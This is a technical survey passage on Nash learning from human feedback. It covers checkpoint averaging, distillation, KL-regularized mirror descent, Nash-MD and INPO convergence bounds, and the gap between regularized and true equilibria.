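Poker researchers already play the average by sampling from past models. Counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for solving poker, also has an average that converges while its individual strategies typically don't. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) stores the network from every iteration, draws one at the start of each game and uses it until the game ends. The compute per decision doesn't depend on the number of iterations. Later networks are more likely to be drawn, so the weak early ones count for less.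 *DREAM* (2020), another paper on learning in such games, describes the procedure as "mathematically equivalent" to playing the average strategy, with the disk space it needs as a minor drawback.

Poker networks are tiny, so storing them takes little disk space. Steinberger calculates that 25,000 of them would fit in 10 gigabytes. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 42 checkpoints would need 588 gigabytes and 1,000 would need 14 terabytes. A company training such models can afford this storage, though its cost grows in proportion to model size.

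Memory is a bigger problem, since a model must be loaded before it can respond. A company that already runs hundreds of copies of its model could replace each copy with a different checkpoint and send each request to one at random, but someone with a single machine would have to load a new model for almost every response. Testing also gets harder, because a flaw in one of 1,000 checkpoints would appear in only a small fraction of the mixture's responses.

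A developer may not need every checkpoint. In the running example, choosing among the policies from steps 6, 18 and 35 with probabilities of about 23%, 50% and 27% reproduces the equilibrium. These weights come from solving a small game in which the three policies are the moves, which requires only their win rates against each other. If there were many more possible responses, three checkpoints would rarely be enough. Steinberger also found that performance fell when he kept only a random sample of the networks.

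### Averaging tokens or weights gives a different policy

Averaging multiplies the computation if we instead combine the checkpoints' probabilities for each next token, because every token then needs a forward pass through every checkpoint. A simple average of those probabilities also doesn't produce the right mixture. Suppose one checkpoint always answers "Yes, definitely" and another always answers "No, never". The mixture gives each answer half the time, but averaging token by token gives "Yes, never" a quarter of the time.

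Weighting each checkpoint by the probability it gave to the text so far reproduces the mixture exactly. The second checkpoint then has a weight of zero after "Yes". This still requires running all the checkpoints, so drawing one at random takes much less compute.

Averaging the checkpoints' parameters produces a single network, which is as cheap to run as any other. Munos and colleagues use this idea in Nash-EMA, where EMA stands for exponential moving average. After each step, the averaged parameters become

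θ̄ₜ = (1 − β) · θₜ + β · θ̄ₜ₋₁,

where θₜ are the current parameters and β is slightly below one. (They print θ₀, the initial parameters, in place of θ̄ₜ₋₁, which must be a slip.) The current model trains against the averaged one, with a KL penalty toward the starting model, and either can be the final output.

Nash-EMA has no convergence proof. Munos and colleagues note that the averaged network may not equal the mixture of past policies, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. They use the averaged network as a first-order approximation to the mixture, citing other deep learning work where averaging parameters worked well.

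Even for a tabular policy whose parameters are log-probabilities, averaging parameters gives a geometric mean of the policies. If one policy gives a response half the time and another gives it once in a million, an equal mixture of the two gives it 25% of the time, but the policy with averaged parameters gives it only about 0.1% of the time. This difference matters in self-play with cyclic preferences because responses nearly disappear and then return.

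The moving average also gives little weight to older models. With β = 0.999, one of the values Munos and colleagues used, it covers roughly the last 1,000 of their 10,000 training steps. If a cycle takes much longer than that, the average will cycle too.

### Distilling the mixture into one network

A developer could instead train a new network to imitate the mixture. The idea goes back to fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player repeatedly plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. In constant-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

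The neural version comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016). One network learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and a second learns to imitate the first one's past behavior. The second network trains on a random sample drawn evenly from the whole history, so it approximates the average strategy. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) and *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also train a separate network for the average.

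Imitation introduces errors. Steinberger proves that even a perfect learner can miss the true average, because it sees only a finite sample of past behavior. In Leduc poker, a simplified six-card game, the stored networks were harder to exploit than the distilled network, although he chose settings that favored distillation. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that in Matching Pennies, a game with two moves, fictitious play converged in 200 iterations and the neural version took more than 3,000. The neural version also has to learn the best responses, which accounts for some of the delay.

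In a preference game, if a network π distilled from the mixture π̄ has KL(π̄‖π) = ε, its duality gap is at most √(2ε) larger than the mixture's. To guarantee an increase of at most 0.1, ε must be at most 0.005 for the whole response, or 0.00005 per token for a response of 100 tokens. This is a worst case, since errors between equally good responses don't widen the gap, but the guarantee is hard to keep for long responses.

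### Making the last policy the average

Cai and colleagues showed how to turn any guarantee about the average into one about the last iterate. Each player runs a no-regret algorithm privately and plays the running average of the policies the algorithm has produced so far. The algorithm requires each response's win rate against the opponent's private policy, but the player sees only win rates against the opponent's average.

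Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, the player can work out the missing numbers. If w̄ₜ(y) is the win rate of y against the opponent's average at step t, the win rate against the opponent's latest private policy is

wₜ(y) = t · w̄ₜ(y) − (t − 1) · w̄ₜ₋₁(y).

The averaging therefore does not change how the private algorithms run. With optimistic updates, the policies the players actually use have a gap of at most 4 log n/T after every step T.

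This subtraction magnifies measurement errors. If each estimated win rate can be off by 0.01, the recovered number at step 42 can be off by as much as 0.83. When players see only the results of individual comparisons, Cai and colleagues compensate by collecting t⁴ times as many samples at step t as at the first step, or over three million times as many at step 42. The guaranteed rate falls to roughly T^(−1/5), where T now counts individual comparisons.

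The method suits separate players who can't see each other's policies. A developer training a language model controls both sides and can measure win rates against the private policy directly, so the reduction amounts to ordinary self-play plus an average. Cai and colleagues point out that, if only the final step matters, one can run any no-regret algorithm and output the average at the end. They also list having to compute a running average as a limitation. Averaging is easy for a table of probabilities, but with a language model the developer would have to store past checkpoints or distill them again at every step.

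## How does a KL penalty toward a reference model make the last model converge?

Plain self-play drifts away from a full-support equilibrium because every policy ties with it, so the win rates provide no pull toward it. A KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model adds that pull. The policy at the final training step then converges, but to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

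### The regularized game

Take a reference model μ, usually the model as it was before preference training, and a strength τ > 0. In the regularized game each player pays τ times the KL divergence of its policy from μ, and the other player receives that payment. The first player's payoff becomes

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π‖μ) + τ · KL(π′‖μ).

The payoffs still add up to one and the game remains symmetric, so its value is still 1/2. Munos and colleagues want the penalty because a learned preference model is more accurate on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because developers may need to keep the model close to a policy they know is safe.

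Against a fixed opponent π′, a player now maximizes P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π‖μ). This is the RLHF problem with the win rate as the score, and its solution is proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ). The regularized equilibrium π_τ is its own best reply, so

log π_τ(y) = log μ(y) + P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ + constant.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under μ, and one wins 60% of comparisons against π_τ while the other wins 50%. With τ = 0.1, the first is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second under π_τ. With τ = 0.01, it is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely. Win rates differ by at most one, so every response that μ can produce has nonzero probability under π_τ.

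The same condition shows that there is only one such equilibrium. If p and q both satisfy it, subtracting one equation from the other gives

log(p(y)/q(y)) = (P(y ≻ p) − P(y ≻ q))/τ + constant.

Multiplying both sides by p(y) − q(y) and summing over all responses turns the left side into KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p). The right side becomes (1/2 − P(p ≻ q) − P(q ≻ p) + 1/2)/τ, which is zero because the two win rates add up to one. Both divergences are therefore zero, and p equals q. Munos and colleagues' uniqueness proof uses the same cancellation.

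The penalty also fixes a problem with near-duplicate responses, which can give the original game infinitely many equilibria. Two equally good paraphrases have the same win rate, so π_τ gives them probabilities in the same ratio as μ does.

In the running example with μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and τ = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium is about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445). Against it, a wins 52.2% of comparisons, b wins 43.2%, and c wins 52.9%, so it isn't quite an equilibrium of the original game.

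### An inward pull against an outward drift

Mirror descent works on the regularized game as before, except that the penalized win rate

gₜ(y) = P(y ≻ πₜ) − τ · log(πₜ(y)/μ(y))

replaces the win rate. The new policy is πₜ(y) · exp(η · gₜ(y)) / Zₜ. Written out, this is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)).

Each step therefore moves the log-probabilities a fraction ητ of the way back toward the reference, then applies the usual multiplicative-weights factor.

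The change in the divergence from π_τ splits exactly into two parts:

KL(π_τ‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(π_τ‖πₜ) = [log Zₜ − η · (average of gₜ under πₜ)] − ητ · [KL(π_τ‖πₜ) + KL(πₜ‖π_τ)].

The first bracket is the outward drift from plain self-play, with penalized win rates in place of plain ones. The second part is the pull, which comes from the calculation in the uniqueness proof, with πₜ and π_τ in place of p and q.

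The pull is proportional to η and the drift to η², so the pull is stronger when η is small enough. The drift also fades as the policy approaches π_τ, because every response has the same penalized win rate there. A fixed step size is therefore enough for convergence.

On the first step of the running example, with η = 1 and τ = 0.1, the drift adds 0.0046 and the pull removes 0.0209. The divergence falls from 0.1010 to 0.0847. Later steps look like this:

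| Step | a | b | c | KL(π_τ‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.1010 |
| 6 | 0.165 | 0.314 | 0.521 | 0.0383 |
| 12 | 0.253 | 0.222 | 0.525 | 0.0142 |
| 18 | 0.316 | 0.243 | 0.441 | 0.0055 |
| 24 | 0.295 | 0.291 | 0.414 | 0.0021 |
| 30 | 0.265 | 0.297 | 0.438 | 0.0008 |

With the penalty, the policy still circles, but each loop is much smaller than the last. Without it, a policy with the same start and step size spiraled outward, and its divergence from the equilibrium more than doubled in 30 steps.

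Close to π_τ the behavior is easy to calculate. A step shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of 1 − ητ and adds a sideways movement of ηω times that distance, where ω is the speed of rotation, about 0.204 here. The divergence behaves like a squared distance, so each step multiplies it by

(1 − ητ)² + η²ω².

This is 0.851 for η = 1 and τ = 0.1. It is below one whenever η is less than 2τ/(τ² + ω²), or about 3.9 here. A weaker penalty requires smaller steps. With τ = 0.01 the limit on η drops to about 0.46, so at η = 1 the policy moves away from the regularized equilibrium again.

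### The contraction proof

That calculation holds only near the equilibrium, and only for a game whose rotation speed is known. Liu and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every preference game and from every policy that training can reach. If η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), then

KL(π_τ‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ/2) · KL(π_τ‖πₜ).

The proof starts from an identity that follows from the form of the update:

KL(π_τ‖πₜ) − KL(π_τ‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) = η · Σ gₜ(y) (π_τ(y) − πₜ₊₁(y)).

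At the equilibrium, every response has the same penalized win rate, so subtracting that rate from gₜ leaves the sum unchanged. The right side then separates into three pieces.

- The penalty contributes ητ · [KL(π_τ‖πₜ) − KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) + KL(πₜ₊₁‖π_τ)]. The last divergence only helps, so the proof drops it.
- The difference between win rates against πₜ₊₁ and win rates against π_τ contributes zero, by the same cancellation as before.
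- The update used win rates against πₜ, although the policy has since moved to πₜ₊₁. This costs at most (η/2τ) · KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) + (ητ/2) · KL(π_τ‖πₜ₊₁).

The third piece corresponds to the drift. Moving the opponent from πₜ to πₜ₊₁ changes any win rate by at most half the total change in probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the square of that total by 2 · KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ). The rest is the inequality xy ≤ x²/τ + τy²/4. (The published proof drops a factor of 2 from Pinsker's inequality, but it also assumes that win rates change twice as fast as they can. Correcting both gives the same constants.)

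Putting the pieces together gives

(1 − ητ/2) · KL(π_τ‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ‖πₜ) − (1 − ητ − η/2τ) · KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ).

The condition on η makes the last bracket nonnegative, so we can drop that term. Since 1 − ητ ≤ (1 − ητ/2)², dividing by 1 − ητ/2 finishes the proof.

With τ = 0.1, the largest allowed step size is 0.196, and at that size the divergence falls by at least about 1% per step. After 1,000 steps it is at least 19,000 times smaller. If training begins at μ, the starting divergence is KL(π_τ‖μ). In the regularized game π_τ gets at least 1/2 against μ, so τ · KL(π_τ‖μ) ≤ P(π_τ ≻ μ) − 1/2 ≤ 1/2. The starting divergence is therefore at most 1/(2τ), or 5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and after 1,000 steps the divergence is below 0.0003.

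The bound is cautious. In the running example with this step size, the divergence near the equilibrium really falls by about 3.7% per step.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, came earlier and differs from this update in one place. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

πₜ^μ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ),

and then takes an ordinary mirror descent step from this mixture, with the mixture also serving as the opponent:

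πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ η · P(π ≻ πₜ^μ) − KL(π‖πₜ^μ) ].

In closed form, πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ^μ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ^μ)). Mirror descent on the regularized game starts from the same mixture but uses win rates against πₜ.

Playing against the mixture makes the proof short. The definition of the mixture gives, for any policy q,

KL(q‖πₜ^μ) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(q‖πₜ) + ητ · KL(q‖μ) − ητ · KL(πₜ^μ‖μ).

Set q = π_τ and add the usual bound for a mirror descent step, for which Munos and colleagues use an error term of 2η². The result is

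KL(π_τ‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ‖πₜ) + η · [1/2 − P_τ(π_τ ≻ πₜ^μ)] + 2η².

The bracket is never positive, because π_τ gets at least 1/2 against every policy in the regularized game. It takes this form only because the same policy, πₜ^μ, appears in both the win rate and the KL term. What remains is

KL(π_τ‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ‖πₜ) + 2η².

With a fixed step this bound stops improving at 2η/τ, where the shrinkage and the error term balance. Munos and colleagues therefore let the step decay as ηₜ = 2/(τ(t + 2)). By induction,

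KL(π_τ‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

At τ = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 0.8 nats. In the running example, the divergence is only 0.10 nats before training starts, so the bound is useless there until about step 7,900.

Hoeffding's lemma, which gave the regret bound for the average policy, tightens the error term from 2η² to η²/8. This makes the final bound 16 times smaller, or 0.05 nats after 1,000 steps, but it still shrinks only like 1/T.

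The table compares how many steps the published bounds require to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01, assuming that training starts at μ and mirror descent uses its largest allowed step size.

| τ | Mirror descent on the regularized game | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 631 | 80,000 |
| 0.01 | about 85,000 | 8 million |

Both columns grow roughly like 1/τ², so a penalty ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many steps. This is the main drawback of a small τ. The next section covers the drawback of a large one.

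With a fixed step size, Nash-MD keeps some error, but that error can be far smaller than the bound. Substituting one Nash-MD step into the next shows that the mixtures πₜ^μ follow mirror descent on a regularized game, with step size η(1 − ητ) and penalty τ/(1 − ητ). The mixtures therefore approach the equilibrium of a game with a slightly stronger penalty, and πₜ approaches the best reply to that equilibrium. In the running example with η = 1 and τ = 0.1, the limit of πₜ is within 0.001 nats of π_τ, while the bound allows 20. With a small enough fixed step, Nash-MD also converges exponentially, though to a point slightly away from π_τ. The slow 1/T rate comes from the decaying step size that the proof needs.

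Sampling from the mixture is hard for a language model because the normalizer is a sum over all possible responses, which can't be computed. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' next-token scores, sample one token, and repeat. This requires running both models for every token of the opponent's response. It also samples from a different distribution than the original mixture, because the normalizer at each token depends on the text so far. They leave the size of this difference to future work.

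Their neural version also departs from the theorem by keeping the mixing weight ητ fixed, typically at 0.125 or more. In the theorem, ητ equals 2/(t + 2), which falls to 0.002 after 1,000 steps.

### INPO and its boundedness assumption

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid sampling from the mixture. Their method, INPO, collects winners y⁺ and losers y⁻ just as iterated IPO does, and minimizes the average of

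(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − η/2)², where h(y) = log(π(y)/πₜ^μ(y)).

This is the IPO loss with the mixture as its reference. The unknown normalizer cancels in h(y⁺) − h(y⁻), so the loss needs only the log-probabilities of the sampled responses under the current and reference models. By the same regression argument as for IPO, the exact minimizer is the mirror descent step on the regularized game. Unlike SPPO, this method doesn't require a separate estimate of each response's win rate.

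INPO includes both kinds of IPO from the discussion of self-play as special cases. Setting ητ = 0 removes the fixed reference and gives iterated IPO, while setting ητ = 1 makes μ the only reference and gives Online IPO.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with the same decaying step as Nash-MD,

KL(π_τ‖π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C = max(Bτ, 1).

This bound is at best four times weaker than the Nash-MD bound. The constant B comes from assuming that the log-ratio log(πₜ(y)/μ(y)) stays between −B and B for every response y throughout training. The proof needs a limit like this because the penalized win rate contains the log-ratio, so a single huge value could produce a huge step. The paper does not check this assumption for a trained model.

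For a tabular policy with exact updates, the assumption always holds. Each step shrinks the spread of the log-ratios by a factor of 1 − ητ and adds at most η, so the spread never exceeds 1/τ. Then B is at most 1/τ and C equals one. Liu and colleagues' proof for the same update doesn't need the assumption.

A neural network, however, only approximately minimizes the loss on sampled responses. Training can lower the probability of a response that never appears in the samples, and no term in the loss prevents this.

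The step sizes used in practice are also far larger than the theorem allows. In their language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues ran INPO with 1/η set to 0.002 or 0.01 and ητ fixed at 1/3. Taken literally, the first setting means η = 500 and τ ≈ 0.0007, for which the theorem would allow a step of about 0.0013. The contraction theorem therefore doesn't explain why such runs stay stable. A possible reason is that a few epochs of training on each batch of comparisons probably move the model much less than fully minimizing the loss would.

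### Whole conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) extends the regularized game to conversations of H turns. A judge sees two finished conversations that began with the same prompt and picks one. The penalty is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's distributions over whole conversations, which equals the expected sum of the divergences at each turn. The game again has a unique equilibrium.

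A single reply is hard to judge because the verdict comes only at the end of the conversation. The MTPO algorithm defines the value of a reply as the probability that the conversation will eventually beat one produced by the opponent, minus τ times the penalties still to come. The player continues from the current turn, but the opponent's conversation runs from the beginning, since the judge compares complete conversations. MTPO applies the regularized mirror descent step at every turn, with this value in place of the win rate.

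The divergence after T steps is at most 32HQ²/(τ²(T + 1)), where Q bounds the size of the values. Q depends on the smallest probability that μ gives to any available reply, which can be tiny for a language model. Munos and colleagues point out that the bound for Nash-MD has no such term. But with a single turn, MTPO's update is the one that Liu and colleagues analyze, and their bound doesn't depend on that probability either, so in that case the dependence comes from the proof of MTPO's bound.

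Shani and colleagues note that a turn can also be a single token. The policy then only has to normalize over the vocabulary at each step, which brings the theory closer to how language models work, but H becomes large. For a 100-token response with τ = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 steps is 320 nats even if Q is only 1.

### Other penalties

The KL divergence fits mirror descent so neatly because the update already uses it to limit movement. *RSPO* adds a general penalty R(π, μ) to the SPPO loss and proves that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the matching regularized game. This takes only one extra term in the training code. The proof builds on magnetic mirror descent, an earlier method that also pulls the policy toward a reference. (As printed, the update multiplies the win rates by η but not the penalty, which would give the equilibrium for strength τ/η. Multiplying both gives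 the stated result.)

The theorem requires η to be at most τ and the penalty to curve at least as strongly as the KL term that limits movement. The usual penalty, KL(π‖μ), meets the curvature condition exactly. The reversed divergence KL(μ‖π), which the paper also tests, generally doesn't. Its second derivative with respect to π(y) is μ(y)/π(y)², while that of the usual penalty is 1/π(y), so it curves too little for responses that training has raised above their reference probability. The condition fails once there are two such responses. A sum of the two divergences satisfies the condition because adding a convex term can't reduce the curvature.

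The sum was also the best penalty in the paper's experiments with Mistral-7B, a small open model. Adding it to SPPO raised the win rate from 28.5% to 35.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline and corrects for length. The gain on Gemma-2B was much smaller, from 50.5% to 51.8%. These results show that a penalty can improve benchmark scores, but they don't measure the distance to any equilibrium.

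### Faster convergence when preferences are nearly additive

The contraction proof allows for the worst possible preferences. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure how much worse than a simple score the preferences really are. Let δ be the smallest number for which some score f satisfies

|P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − (f(y) − f(y′))| ≤ δ

for every pair of responses. If δ is zero, the win rate of y against any opponent is f(y) plus a constant that depends only on the opponent. The opponent then has no effect on which responses gain probability, nothing rotates, and the regularized equilibrium is simply the RLHF solution with score f.

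The size of a cycle is the sum of P − 1/2 around three responses. In general, δ is between a third of the largest cycle's size and its full size. In the running example that sum is 1.1 and δ is 0.37, close to its maximum of 0.5. For three responses that follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores 0, 0.5 and 1, the sum is only 0.014 and δ is 0.0046. Here δ isn't zero because differences in Bradley–Terry scores give the log-odds of a preference, not its probability.

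Their algorithm takes two steps per round. It first finds the opponent's best reply to πₜ in the regularized game, νₜ(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ πₜ)/τ). It then updates the policy against that reply:

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ P(π ≻ νₜ) − τ · KL(π‖μ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖πₜ) ].

If η is at most τ/δ², the divergence from π_τ shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ in every round. With τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed step, that factor is 1.07 for the running example and about 470 for the Bradley–Terry example, where one or two rounds are enough. When δ is below τ, the algorithm can drop the last KL term and move directly to the best reply. The total variation distance to π_τ (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) then shrinks by a factor of at least (τ/δ)² each round.

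The same idea improves Liu and colleagues' theorem for ordinary mirror descent. Additive preferences cancel out of the third part of their proof, so the step-size limit can rise from τ/(τ² + 0.5) to τ/(τ² + 2δ²). In the running example, the limit rises only from 0.196 to 0.36.

The faster rate requires knowing δ, and Koriyama and Liang acknowledge that calculating it exactly may be hard in practice. Overestimating δ makes training slower than necessary, and underestimating it voids the guarantee. For a language model, δ is a worst case over every response that μ can produce, however unlikely. If a judge always prefers b to a, c to b and a to c, δ is already 0.5 for that prompt, and the bound is no better than for the most cyclic preferences possible.

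## How far is the regularized equilibrium from the true one?

With a KL penalty, training settles on π_τ, the equilibrium of the regularized game. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies π_τ with the quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always. π_τ can lose in the original game, as it does in the running example against a rival that always answers c. How much it loses depends on the rival, τ and the reference model μ.

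### The guarantee that survives

In the regularized game, π_τ gets at least 1/2 against every rival π′. Moving the penalty terms to the other side gives its guarantee in the original game:

P(π_τ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − τ · KL(π′‖μ) + τ · KL(π_τ‖μ).

A rival's win rate against π_τ is at most 50%, plus τ for each nat of the rival's KL divergence from the reference μ, minus τ for each nat of π_τ's own divergence from μ. With τ = 0.01, a rival 10 nats from μ wins at most 60% of comparisons. A rival that draws 64 responses from μ and returns the one the judge prefers is at most 64 times as likely as μ to give any particular response, so it is at most log 64 ≈ 4.2 nats from μ and wins at most 54.2%.

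The reference policy μ has zero KL divergence from itself, so π_τ always beats it by at least τ · KL(π_τ‖μ). The true equilibrium π⋆ has no such guarantee. In the running example, π⋆ only ties with μ, while π_τ at τ = 0.1 beats μ 52.1% of the time.

The condition that defines π_τ also gives the exact win rate of any response y against it. Averaging the condition over π_τ fixes the unknown constant, which leaves

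P(y ≻ π_τ) = 1/2 + τ · [log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π_τ‖μ)].

The responses that beat π_τ are the ones whose log-probability training raised by more than the average. The penalty stops these increases too early. The duality gap of π_τ in the original game is 2τ times the largest value of the bracketed term. Only π_τ satisfies the formula for every response, so if measured win rates don't match the log-ratios, training hasn't reached π_τ.

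### When the reference rarely gives the better response

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and A beats B 70% of the time. The true equilibrium always answers A. Let the reference give A only 10% of the time, so its odds are 1 to 9. Whatever the opponent plays, A's win rate is 0.2 higher than B's, so the odds of A under π_τ are

(1/9) · exp(0.2/τ).

The table shows the result for four penalties. The "floor" is the win rate that the bound guarantees against a rival that always answers A. The last column is the number of mirror descent steps, starting from μ, after which Liu and colleagues' contraction bound guarantees that the policy is within 0.01 nats of π_τ.

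| τ | Probability of A | Win rate against always-A | Floor | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 34.6% | 5.4% | 147 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 39.0% | 31.1% | 631 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 47.2% | 46.4% | about 2,800 |
| 0.02 | 99.96% | 49.99% | 49.99% | about 19,600 |

At τ = 0.1 the policy gives the worse response more than half the time, even though that response loses 70% of judgments. Halving τ nearly fixes this but takes over four times as many steps. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) also describe how a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from the original one.

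Chen and colleagues define one duality gap for the regularized game and another for the original game. Reporting only the regularized gap during training can hide this error. That gap is zero for every policy in the table, while the original gap is 0.22 at τ = 0.1.

### The same game with a different reference

A small τ isn't always necessary. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three equal groups, each with one firm preference and no opinion on the other pairs. One group prefers y₂ to y₁, another y₁ to y₃, and the last y₃ to y₂. Each response therefore beats one rival two thirds of the time and loses to the other two thirds of the time, and the equilibrium chooses each response with probability one third.

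If the reference μ is also uniform, every response ties with it, so μ satisfies the condition for π_τ. The regularized equilibrium then equals the true one for every τ.

If the reference now gives y₁ 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 is about (0.63, 0.30, 0.07). The response y₂ wins 59% of comparisons against it, so the duality gap is 0.19. The reference's gap is 0.23, so even an exact solution of the regularized game is only slightly better than the reference here.

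A uniform reference gives no bias in this game because it is already the equilibrium. More generally, if an equilibrium π⋆ has full support, all responses tie against it, so π⋆ can satisfy the condition for π_τ only if it equals μ, in which case no training was needed.

How fast the bias shrinks as τ falls also depends on the game. With a clear winner, as in the two-response game, it shrinks exponentially once τ is small enough, and the gap is below 10⁻⁸ at τ = 0.01. With a cycle, it shrinks only in proportion to τ. In the running example with the usual reference, the gap is about 0.06 at τ = 0.1 and 0.009 at τ = 0.01. A weak penalty therefore slows convergence most on the prompts where the game differs most from ordinary RLHF.

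### Why the bound is weak for language

If μ is uniform over n responses, every policy is within log n nats of it, so the gap of π_τ is at most 2τ log n. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) gives a similar bound for general games, which is τ times the logarithm of the number of joint moves, plus a term for the error in solving the regularized game. For two players with n responses each, the first term is again 2τ log n. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) similarly bounds the distance between the regularized and true equilibria by the regularization weight in games that last many moves.

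A developer who wants a gap of at most ε can therefore choose τ in advance. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) sets τ = ε/(4 log n), which allows half of ε for the bias and the rest for unfinished training. Its theorem requires roughly 1/(ηε) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a step size η of at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1). With three responses and ε = 0.01, τ is about 0.0023 and η is at most 0.14. With the 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, η would have to be below 10^−470.

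The limit on η comes from that particular proof, and Liu and colleagues' step size doesn't depend on n. But log n is about 1,080 for these responses, so keeping the bias below a gap of 0.1 requires τ ≈ 0.00005. At that τ, their bound guarantees only that the divergence shrinks by a factor of e every 470 million steps.

A real reference model μ is far from uniform, but a guarantee against every rival still requires a very small τ. A 300-token response that averages one nat per token has a log-probability of −300 under μ, so a rival that always gives this response has a KL divergence of 300 nats from μ. To guarantee π_τ a 45% win rate against this rival, τ must be below about 0.00017, ignoring the credit for π_τ's own divergence from μ.

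The gap itself can be large, not only the bound on it. Suppose a response with reference probability e^−300 beats every other response every time, and the others all tie. Its odds under π_τ are about exp(0.5/τ − 300). At τ = 0.01 the odds are e^−250, so π_τ would almost never give this response and would lose almost every comparison to it. The response becomes more likely than not only when τ is below 1/600.

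This example is unrealistic for human preferences, though, because a good answer usually has a vast number of good paraphrases. If one in a thousand of the reference's responses is excellent, a rival that gives only those, in the same proportions, is only log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats from the reference. At τ = 0.01 it can win at most 57% of comparisons. The worst case needs one exact wording to beat all its paraphrases. An automated judge with a quirk could favor one wording that much, but a developer wouldn't want a model to learn that wording.

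A small τ can also make training unstable. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study self-play with gradient updates to a policy's parameters. They prove last-iterate convergence only when τ exceeds a minimum that depends on the smallest probability μ gives to any response. This minimum rises as that probability falls, but tightening the bias bound requires a smaller τ. In their experiments with small τ, the distance to the regularized equilibrium didn't fall steadily. They leave open whether the minimum is necessary for convergence or only for their proof.

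### Learning the regularized equilibrium from data

Munos and colleagues assume that a preference model is already available, whereas Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, ask how many comparisons a learner needs when it has to infer the preferences from individual verdicts. They still target π_τ, and they measure a policy's shortfall as 1/2 minus its worst payoff in the regularized game. They point out that a shortfall of ε guarantees a win rate of 0.5 − ε in the original game only if the penalty is negligible. Otherwise the penalty per nat weakens the guarantee further.

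Their first algorithm works from a fixed dataset. It fits a preference model, keeps every candidate model that nearly agrees with the fit on the data, and picks the policy with the best worst case over both rivals and candidates. With N candidate models, n comparisons and an allowed failure probability δ, the shortfall is at most

4 · √(2 log(N/δ) · C/n).

The coverage coefficient C measures how much larger the squared error can be on comparisons between π_τ and a rival policy than on the comparisons in the dataset. If N/δ is a million and n is 60,000, the bound is 0.09 for C = 1 but 0.86 for C = 100, which is too large to be useful.

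Ye and colleagues expect C to be extremely large for language models because the policies are so far apart. They cite an earlier RLHF study in which responses became, on average, more than e^25 times as likely as under the starting model. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two small open chat models, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B.

At τ ≈ 0.0007 per nat, the weaker of the two INPO penalties in the COMAL paper, a rival 25 nats from the reference could gain at most 1.7 percentage points, which hardly matters. If the smaller Gemma were the reference and the larger one a rival 456 nats away, the bound would be 30 points.

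The second algorithm collects new comparisons in rounds. In each round, the main policy is the regularized equilibrium for the current preference model. It plays against a second policy, the "enhancer", which looks for responses on which the candidate models still disagree. The number of rounds T depends on how often a model fitted to all the earlier comparisons can still mispredict new ones. With T = 10, N/δ = 10⁶ and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 300,000 comparisons per round.

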